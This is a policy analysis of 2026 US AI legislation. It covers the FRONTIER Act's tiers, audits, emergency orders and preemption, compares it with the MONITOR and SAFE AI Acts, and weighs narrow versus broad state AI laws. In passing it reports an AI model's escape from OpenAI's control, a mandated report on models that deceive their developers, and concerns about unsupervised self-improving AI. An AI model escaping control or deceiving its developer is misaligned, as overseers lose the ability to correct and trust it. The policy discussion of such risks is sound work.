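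People also disagreed about which laws the draft would displace. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentioned the three state frontier laws, which the draft would replace with national versions, and two Californian laws on training data and watermarks. The office promised that states could still regulate how businesses use AI. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to read the draft's preemption much more broadly. No earlier preemption statute had used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and in similar cases judges had looked at what a state law did in practice. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing.

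By that reasoning, Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's rewritten AI law and Texas's HB 149, and perhaps many laws on children's chatbots. The draft would then have removed rules on discrimination and child safety and added almost none of its own. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

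Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, made a similar complaint in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which ArcaMax reprinted. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Sponsors can satisfy that principle by preempting less or by adding protections for children and consumers, which would make the bill even broader. A strict opponent of everything-bagel lawmaking would have to prefer less preemption, but Steinhauser's complaint doesn't favor either option.

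Other critics thought the draft was too weak. The House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this criticism was misguided because almost no stronger bill existed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour.

None of the objections described here was that the draft covered too many subjects. Bullock left out its education and research sections because they were mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk, but did not ask the sponsors to delete them. This is only weak evidence that breadth was harmless, because a committee chair who dislikes a 45-section bill can decline to schedule it without publishing an objection.

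### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, keeps the usual computing threshold for a frontier model and creates three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It must publish a report with each release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
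- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

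The July bill's spending test changes which companies need a safety framework. A laboratory that earned $200 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would need one under the bill, but not under the June draft, because its annual revenue was far below $500 million. A retailer with $20 billion in sales that spent $300 million training a frontier model would have needed a framework under the draft but wouldn't under the bill. The laboratory is probably closer to the frontier, so the new test fits the bill's purpose better.

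It would still leave a laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned almost nothing in the lowest tier, though the June draft would not have covered such a laboratory at all. The official who runs the programme may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

### Incident reports and audits

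A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If someone's life was in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would apparently cover July's attack on Hugging Face, which California's SB 53 did not cover. The June draft already had this broader definition. But the 72 hours would still have started late, since OpenAI says it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it.

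The yearly audit of large developers resembles the one in Illinois and checks whether a company follows its own framework. The assessment of very large developers also covers whether the framework is good enough, and the assessor must report at least every six months. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The numbers are invented, but a real assessment would also depend on odds that nobody can measure precisely.

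If the assessor finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to say what it will do about it. The assessor then has a week to judge the plan, and the company sends the plan and the assessor's judgment to the Commerce Department. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for rejecting the assessor's advice. Bullock had complained about this gap in the June draft. The new bill addresses it only for imminent catastrophic risks, which the assessor must refer to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

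The total paperwork is still small. A very large developer with three releases a year would produce about 14 routine documents, compared with eight under SB 53. Ten such developers would produce about 140, compared with 60,000 assessments under the hypothetical broad law described earlier.

### Emergency orders and preemption

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, when the secretary issued a final order, or a week after the secretary ruled on a company's challenge, whichever came first. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and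 anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit matters because the Trump administration had already improvised a restriction using export controls. On 12 June, as Bullock describes, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The bill would have set deadlines for such a decision, required written reasons and provided for court review, although an administration could still try to justify an order on other grounds.

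The bill also narrows preemption to three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws targeted. Colorado's and Texas's laws should not be preempted. But the July bill drops the three-year limit, so it would displace fewer laws, but indefinitely.

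The bill would also displace the state laws too early. Preemption would take effect immediately, while companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. For up to a year after enactment, a developer might have no legal duty to maintain a safety framework.

### The two texts compared

| Provision | June draft | July bill | Result |
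|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Kept |
| Smallest developers covered | More than $50 million in annual revenue | No minimum revenue | Strengthened |
| Report at each release | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Safety framework | Revenue above $500 million a year | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Kept, with a new test |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Strengthened |
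| Model that deceives its developer | Not listed as an incident | Must be reported if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Added |
| Failure of a safety measure | Must be reported | Not listed as an incident | Dropped |
| Audit of compliance | Licensed auditor, every six months | Any qualified independent auditor, every year | Loosened |
| Assessment of whether precautions are adequate | Large developers | Very large developers only | Narrowed |
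| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can halt a model | Added |
| Ownership register | None | Large developers, every year | Added |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of federal violations | None | Dropped |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year authorised for CAISI | Fees that cover registration only | Dropped |
| Preemption | Laws specifically regulating development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date | Narrowed, but made permanent |
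| Schooling, work, cybersecurity and research | 34 sections | None | Dropped |

Even after subjects were removed, the bill still contained a provision that does little to reduce catastrophic risk. The sponsors copied the ownership register, including its list of former shareholders, from New York and Illinois, where it is no more useful for that purpose.

The July bill also changes the definition of a catastrophe. Under the draft, harm from many separate events could be added together to reach the $1 billion threshold. The July bill requires a single incident, as SB 53 does, so it would probably exclude a wave of unrelated frauds, but it adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers.

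### The missing whistleblowers and the missing money

The text of the FRONTIER Act includes neither the draft's whistleblower protection nor its funding. Employees could still report incidents confidentially, because the bill opens the reporting system to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing them for doing so.

Removing the draft's whistleblower clause is a smaller loss than it sounds. Bullock had called the clause seriously defective because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws, including California's, already protected. It left out employees who warned of a grave but legal danger. SB 53 protects some of those employees, and the July bill would probably leave that protection in place, since an employee's warning is not a disclosure by the developer. But Trahan's office had shown some willingness to strengthen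 the federal clause, and removing it ended the chance to do so in this bill.

According to Trahan's office, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and authorises no money for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill's only basis for the office is one line in the definitions.

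That official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, licensing assessors and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. The office would also have to set up the reporting channels and review every developer's incident reports. Without money for staff, it could easily be overloaded with enforcement work. By the add-on test, a budget for the regulator belongs in the bill much more clearly than a register of former shareholders does.

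The sponsors' description of what they kept may explain the omissions. The Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* calls the bill an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". That wording suggests that they divided the draft partly by department or committee, which is different from sorting sections by what they do about catastrophic risk. CAISI, for example, could be covered by another bill, H.R. 9363. A House Science Committee text of that bill from June would create a similar centre in the same place in federal law. But funding that centre would not necessarily pay for the new under secretary's office.

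Some advocates did not treat whistleblower protection as essential. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations set out their minimum demands for a frontier law, which were binding federal standards, mandatory independent evaluations and the right of states to go further. The letter listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. It treated extra rules for children's chatbots the same way, but child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media still signed it.

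### Why critics changed their minds

Several critics of the draft supported or praised the bill. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because its preemption reached too far. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the group backed the bill after the sponsors limited preemption to risks that the federal rules address. Bullock, who had opposed enacting the draft as written, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the strong audit rules.

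Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, so they show some supporters' reasons but don't measure overall support. None of the supporters quoted said that dropping the sections on schools, layoffs or research had won them over. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for concentrating on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone, but the draft's frontier rules had also applied to few companies. The evidence is better for narrowing what a bill takes away than for reducing the number of subjects it covers.

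The timing makes even that conclusion uncertain. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same week that news of the OpenAI escape broke. Cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason for the bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Supporters outside Congress also mentioned recent incidents. By mid-September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

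The escape probably improved the bill's reception more than it changed its contents, since the sponsors had already spent most of seven weeks revising the bill. But they may have added the emergency power late. Even unchanged, the original draft might also have gained supporters in late July. Nobody can separate these effects because the subjects, preemption and duties all changed along with the political mood.

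A vote would have been better evidence than these statements, but the House did not hold one. It referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 narrower bills had reached the House floor by 17 September either.

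### The version that lost its Republican sponsor

In October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Trahan, by contrast, published a summary on 19 November of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The revision no longer preempts stronger state laws, so states could keep requirements that go beyond the federal ones, as ARI's coalition had asked.

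But Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, reports that Trahan says they are still talking. His absence fits the theory of vote trading, because he had wanted preemption from the original deal. The bill still had three Republicans, counting Obernolte, after the sponsors dropped 34 sections on other subjects in July, but it had no Republicans after Trahan weakened its preemption in November. The midterm elections may also have changed both sponsors' calculations, since Democrats won control of Congress and needed a Republican partner in the House less.

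### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

Two other frontier proposals appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

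| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Licensing regime | Yes |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but the commerce secretary can block a release |
| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers answer for models' unintended actions against third parties |
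| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Regulator can require them |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

The three bills are fairly similar in scope, covering a small number of developers and the dangers of the most advanced models, with nothing comparable to the June draft's programme for schools. They differ mainly in how much they require of developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without permission unless the government intervened. Under the MONITOR Act, it would have to wait for approval, so a slow regulator could delay a harmless model as well as a dangerous one.

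The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could make companies limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would easily pass the add-on test, since AI systems that improve themselves without supervision are among the main worries about losing control of AI. It could also cost developers far more than all 34 sections that Obernolte and Trahan dropped.

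The liability rule may also cover harms that are not catastrophes. For example, it could apply if an AI agent wrongly deleted a small firm's records, since that would be an unintended action against a third party. But the threat of paying for small accidents could make developers more careful about large ones, so the rule fits a frontier-only bill better than a duty on hiring bias would.

Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, rank the SAFE AI Act first but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day they wrote, those measures would have begun in June 2028.

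None of the three bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed expires and its sponsors have to start again in the new Congress. The executive branch is already acting without new legislation. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

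## Whether abundance reasoning favours narrow rules

The three frontier bills that Congress was considering in early December contain nothing comparable to the June draft's programme for schools, so a critic of everything-bagel lawmaking should find them easier to like. Written out in steps, the argument for preferring such laws is:

1. A law with too many goals tends to fail at its core purpose.
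2. Broad algorithmic-harm laws have too many goals.
3. Narrow frontier laws do not.
4. So anyone who accepts the everything-bagel complaint should prefer narrow frontier laws to broad algorithmic-harm laws.

Several people have come close to this argument, but nobody appears to have published it in this form, so it is mainly a reconstruction. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praised SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment while giving the state information about risks. But it was comparing SB 53 with SB 1047, which had the same computing threshold and much the same purpose, so despite its title it mostly favoured SB 53 for its lighter duties.

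Dean Ball comes closer to the conclusion. He was a featured speaker at the abundance movement's 2025 conference, according to The New Republic, and he opposed the broad bills in Texas and elsewhere. In Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, he called SB 53 "really-not-very-harmful" and in many ways good. But his objections to other AI laws in that essay concern cost, loose definitions and the Constitution, not the number of goals in a bill.

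Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls himself the "Original Abundance Leader" on his campaign website, which illustrates the idea with shortages of housing, health care and clean energy. Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California’s NIMBYs. Can He Fix America’s Housing Crisis?* (2025) describes him as something of a celebrity among abundance liberals who discussed policy on Klein's podcast in 2023. But a politician can favour both faster housing and narrow AI rules without deriving one from the other. Kevin Frazier did derive a view of AI laws from abundance ideas, but he opposed both narrow and broad ones.

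The steps in this reasoning are also weaker than they look. Texas's HB 1709 had too many goals by almost any standard, but nearly every duty in Colorado's original act served the single purpose of preventing discrimination, and the act was broad because it covered so many firms and decisions. SB 53 did have an extra goal, the CalCompute cluster. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office, listed the cluster beside the safety disclosures and the whistleblower protections as one of the bill's three main achievements.

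The argument would be stronger if it were based on how much work a law requires rather than how many goals it has. On this version, a law fails when its duties exceed what firms can carry out or an agency can check, and a law covering a few developers is less likely to reach that point than one covering thousands of employers. The history of the state and European laws supports this fairly well. But the number of firms a law covers and how much each must do were only part of Klein's complaint.

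### A hiring law can be just as focused

Even the more defensible version of the argument doesn't explain why a law should focus on frontier models. New York City's hiring-audit law has one purpose and covers one kind of decision. A state could go further and place the duties only on vendors of hiring software, who are far fewer than the employers who buy it. Such a law would be about as focused as SB 53.

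Some people who ask for focused laws seem to want this kind of law. The Cicero Institute, a pro-technology think tank, is on a list of abundance organisations kept by one of the movement's umbrella groups. Its *Rejecting AI Planning* tells states to target "specific, demonstrable harms", a standard that biased hiring meets more easily than a catastrophe that has not happened. Reason praised SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms", although the law addresses a kind of disaster that no AI model has yet caused.

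Whether a bill seems narrow also depends on what it is compared with. Gross (2025), in *California v Colorado*, quotes the California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as preferring "more step-by-step approaches to legislation", because going too broad may weaken a law's focus. Yet one of the two bills she was sponsoring at the time closely resembled Colorado's act, so for her a bill on automated decisions across many fields was one step. Gross also calls SB 1047 wide-sweeping, although the bill would have bound only the developers of the most expensive models and the operators of large computing clusters.

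Suppose, using invented figures, that biased hiring software does $1 billion of harm a year, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases. If a focused law on either subject would prevent a fifth of the harm, each law is worth $200 million a year before costs. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the frontier law is worth $2 billion a year, but if it is 1 in 10,000, the frontier law is worth $20 million and the hiring law is worth ten times as much. Removing add-ons might raise the share of harm that either law prevents, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of a disaster, on which the comparison depends.

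Defenders of frontier laws can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to start with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large frontier developers rather than particular models or uses. It argued that the main task of such rules, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. In the example, it would be very useful for a legislature to learn whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and it could do so from a handful of companies.

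That is a good reason for a frontier disclosure law, but it is about the value of information and has little to do with the bagel complaint. It also applies to hiring, where employers hold records that applicants can't see. The tools for collecting that information may be better suited to hiring. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, Ball conceded that impact assessments might make sense for older systems trained to make one or a few decisions, but thought they made almost no sense for models that people can use for nearly anything. Many hiring tools now run on such models, which weakens the case for assessments in hiring, but an assessor can still check who gets an interview.

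### A hundred small laws

Most of San Francisco's rules for affordable housing had one narrow purpose, and Klein objected to their combined effect. So splitting broad AI laws into narrow ones does not answer his objection if the same firms must comply with all of them.

State legislators largely split AI issues into separate bills in 2026. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in the same six months that states enacted 109 AI laws and another 28 on data centres. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* had already described legislators moving from omnibus bills to bills on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing.

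| Period | AI laws enacted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 99 | MultiState |
| All of 2025 | 144 | MultiState |
| All of 2025 | 159 | Brennen |
| January to June 2025 | 121 | Brennen |
| January to June 2026 | 109 | Brennen |

The 2024 figure comes from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, whose total for 2025 differs from Brennen's, presumably because the two count different things as AI laws. By Brennen's count, states passed 268 AI laws in eighteen months. The pace slowed slightly in 2026, and 29 states had enacted at least one by July, compared with 39 a year earlier. His figures predate Illinois's frontier law and several California laws on chatbots and digital replicas.

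These totals overstate the burden on any one firm. Brennen counts at least six laws this year on health insurers' use of AI, for example, and these require nothing of a software startup. Following one product better shows how the laws add up.

Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Three are in force and nine start in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI system, and to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help. Most also protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation. Because the laws overlap, a provider could meet much of what they require with one design.

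The other requirements vary by state. Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate users' ages. Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from telling any user that they are human, while several states forbid this only with minors. Oregon expects providers to draw on clinical expertise when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Connecticut forbids offering a minor any companion chatbot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions, which is a much harder standard to meet than taking reasonable precautions.

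Suppose complying with the first of the twelve laws costs a provider $100,000. If the laws overlap enough that each of the others adds only a tenth of that, the total is $210,000. If each adds half, the total is $650,000. These figures are invented, but they show that the differences between the laws can matter more than their number. Tobey and colleagues are lawyers who advise companies on compliance, so they have some reason to emphasise the differences, but the differences they list are real.

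Frontier laws can accumulate in the same way. Reason warned that five or ten more states with their own definitions would create a patchwork, citing a Michigan bill that covered companies based on their spending, regardless of computing power. California, New York and Illinois have so far avoided this by using the same main thresholds.

Ball reaches the conclusion most favourable to SB 53 but also gives the best evidence against judging a state by its narrowest law. Newsom signed eight AI bills in the 2025 session, and Ball thought SB 53 was arguably among the lightest. AB 853 requires large online platforms to show users whether content came from an AI system, makes hosts such as Hugging Face police the models they offer, and from 2028 requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to build in labels. AB 325, on shared pricing software, carries civil penalties of up to $6 million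 per violation, six times SB 53's maximum, and prison terms of up to three years.

Some of his examples go too far. He suggests that AB 325 could catch the owner of a bed and breakfast who uses software to match nearby hotels' prices. But the clause he quotes forbids coercing another person to adopt a recommended price, and the owner is only setting her own. He also worries that California's chatbot law would make video games remind players that the characters aren't human. But according to Tobey and colleagues, all companion-bot laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots with narrow functions, such as a limited game feature. Even so, a single-subject AI law has given a new duty to a camera maker that will never train a frontier model.

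The best defence of many small laws is that firms in other industries already cope with them. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all follow local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. This argument is convincing for the largest companies but less so for a ten-person startup. Cars and drugs are also awkward examples because federal agencies set most of the safety standards for both.

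The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, takes the opposite view. In December, CCIA (2026) warned that inconsistent state laws can raise compliance costs, though its announcement gave no figure. It asked for "targeted, practical safeguards" and a consistent national approach. Those two requests can conflict, because much of the inconsistency comes from states writing targeted laws.

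A firm's compliance burden depends on all the duties that apply to it, whichever bills they come from. If Colorado's original act were split into eight acts, one each for jobs, loans, housing and so on, with the same duties in each, every act would be narrow, but an employer would have exactly as much work as before. The split would still have a real advantage, because legislators could delay or repeal one act without touching the other seven.

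### Rejecting both kinds, or accepting both

Frazier thinks abundance reasoning creates a presumption against procedure, and a frontier law is mostly procedure. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that helped sponsor the 2025 abundance conference, attacked SB 53 on those grounds. The analyst said the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The New Republic reports that the Abundance Institute urged the White House to try to preempt all state AI rules by executive order. People in the movement have therefore already concluded that neither narrow nor broad state AI laws should survive.

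Reason likes SB 53 but shares some of this worry. Large developers must send California summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and Reason fears that these could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyses and learns from them. Each large developer sends about four summaries a year, so one competent analyst could probably read them all, and the risk is real mainly if the state assigns nobody to do it.

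Klein and Thompson want government to achieve what it sets out to do, and they never proposed rejecting rules in general. By that standard, a frontier-safety law and a discrimination law are both acceptable if they work. An expensive law that prevents a great deal of harm may be better value than a cheap one that prevents none.

Nobody knows yet how well narrow or broad AI laws work, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and Colorado's first act never took effect.

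A narrow law with a fixed computing threshold can lose its effect without anyone amending it. Reason notes that the efficiency of AI training often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations in four years, an eighth as many. The law would still cover the most advanced models at that point if their developers kept using more computing power. But it would miss models that matched today's most dangerous ones with less computing power, so a legislature concerned with outcomes would have to keep lowering the threshold.

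With so little evidence, an abundance advocate who isn't opposed to all regulation can reasonably argue for trying the cheaper experiment first. A disclosure law for eight developers creates dozens of routine documents a year, and legislators can read them before deciding whether to require more. This reasoning favours frontier disclosure laws over laws that require thousands of impact assessments, but it doesn't favour every narrow law. The SAFE AI Act's limits on automated AI research could cost developers far more than Colorado's posted notices will cost employers. A case for the Act would therefore have to rest on something other than low cost, such as the disasters it could prevent.

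### People harmed today

In 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Their letter, quoted in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". The article sides with him, partly because California already had laws on deepfakes and employment discrimination.

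Whatever the members' motives, the veto they requested did not match their complaint very well, because it would not protect anyone from deepfakes. If they wanted SB 1047 to cover all five subjects, they were asking for an everything-bagel law. If they wanted separate laws, SB 1047 was an obstacle only because it took up attention. Ayrapetyan (2024) wrote in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* that other important AI bills had gone largely unnoticed because of it.

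Attention is scarce, but the effects of that scarcity are hard to predict. Ball also complained that the fight over SB 53 had distracted people from California's other AI bills, and he thought bad bills passed without much scrutiny as a result. In public opinion, at least, concern about one kind of AI risk doesn't seem to displace concern about another. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is only partly reassuring, because legislators have limited time even if the public can worry about both.

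Critics of California's record have a stronger point about what the surviving laws do. An opinion piece in the Mountain View Voice says they "rely almost entirely on delayed paperwork", such as incident reports that arrive long after the damage. It also says the state lets algorithms make life-altering decisions about Californians with no meaningful protection. This second claim is slightly overstated, because the state's privacy rules on automated decisions start in January, though they don't cover most smaller businesses.

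SB 53 doesn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a program. It also doesn't apply to the kind of case that has most alarmed the public, in which a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, because one death is far below its threshold. California dealt with chatbots in a separate law that Newsom signed in the same session. Because a narrow law doesn't address other harms, whether people are protected from them depends on what else the legislature passes.

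The position is different when a frontier law also removes protections. This was the main reason consumer groups were angry at the Great American AI Act. J.B. Branch called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Ben Winters said in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026) that Americans wanted action to protect their data, money, livelihoods and communities, and that the draft provided none and often stopped states from acting.

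Both Winters and Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, pointed to separate bills as the alternative. Winters said Congress could pass strong bipartisan bills that members had already introduced. The coalition accepted that workforce training, federal standards and disclosure by large developers were worth having, but wanted Congress to pass them "on their own merits". Its letter called preemption the heart of the proposal and added, "The rest is wrapping." This resembles Klein's complaint about unrelated additions, except that the groups thought the additions were there to win support for preemption, which they considered bad policy.

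Public Knowledge, another consumer group, has a broad AI agenda but still supported a narrow law. In an earlier statement carried by PYMNTS, it backed a civil-society report on eleven AI policy issues and criticised the Senate's approach as centred on industry. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have blocked even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. It endorsed the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, once preemption was limited to catastrophic-risk issues. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails", according to the Office of Lori Trahan. The bill gave consumers no new protection from discrimination or fraud, but Public Knowledge supported it because states could still provide that protection.

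Large companies may still prefer narrow laws for their own reasons. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier bill after opposing similar ones, and described it as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few big states set the national standard (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)). Branch told Common Dreams that the companies had fought meaningful regulation and now wanted help with dangers they had helped to create. He urged lawmakers to distrust the companies' proposed plan.

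Companies' positions on AI bills don't closely track whether a bill is narrow or broad, though. OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied against SB 1047, which, like the Illinois law, was mainly about frontier developers. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the slimmer FRONTIER Act, the technology executives' group TechNet praised their earlier "comprehensive" draft as a constructive starting point. That draft covered far more subjects, but it would also have preempted state law much more broadly. Companies seem to care about how heavy their duties are and which state laws disappear, and they can get what they want on both from a narrow or a broad bill.

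### Separate bills for separate harms

If narrow frontier laws do not cover other harms, legislators could write a separate law for each one, with its own agency and evidence requirements suited to its subject. The divisions below are only an illustration.

| Harm | Who has duties | Useful evidence | Possible enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Frontier developers | Capability tests, incident reports | A specialist AI office |
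| Biased hiring | Software vendors and large employers | Rejection rates for different groups | A civil-rights agency |
| Harm to chatbot users | Chatbot providers | Records of how the product handles crises | The attorney general |
| Wrongful refusal of treatment | Health insurers | Denials, appeals and reversals | The insurance regulator |

Some policy writers have recommended something similar. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that if Britain starts with a narrow safety bill, ministers should openly describe it as an initial part of wider action. Tech Policy Press's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* discusses the catastrophic-risk draft in the US Congress alongside the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a separate bill from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke. Wiener doesn't treat catastrophe as the only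 danger either. He told a Lawfare podcast that his constituents were also nervous about algorithmic discrimination and rapid job loss.

The main advantage of separate, narrow laws is that one can fail without stopping the others. When Colorado postponed its act, it delayed the planned protections in all eight areas, even though some were probably easier to fix than others. A separate law on lending might have taken effect on time.

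The main drawback of narrow bills is political. If every harm gets its own bill, legislators can pass the popular ones and leave the rest. On the same podcast, Wiener said that AI safety did not resonate with people as much as housing or health care. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 companion-chatbot laws that year, some under Republican control and some under Democratic, but only Illinois had passed a full frontier bill, and its governor had not yet signed it. Popularity only partly explains this difference, because Trump's executive order against state AI laws had spared child safety, which made chatbot bills less risky to pass. A small piece of frontier policy did pass as part of a bundle in Connecticut, where a multi-subject law protected whistleblowers at frontier developers without adopting the rest of the California model.

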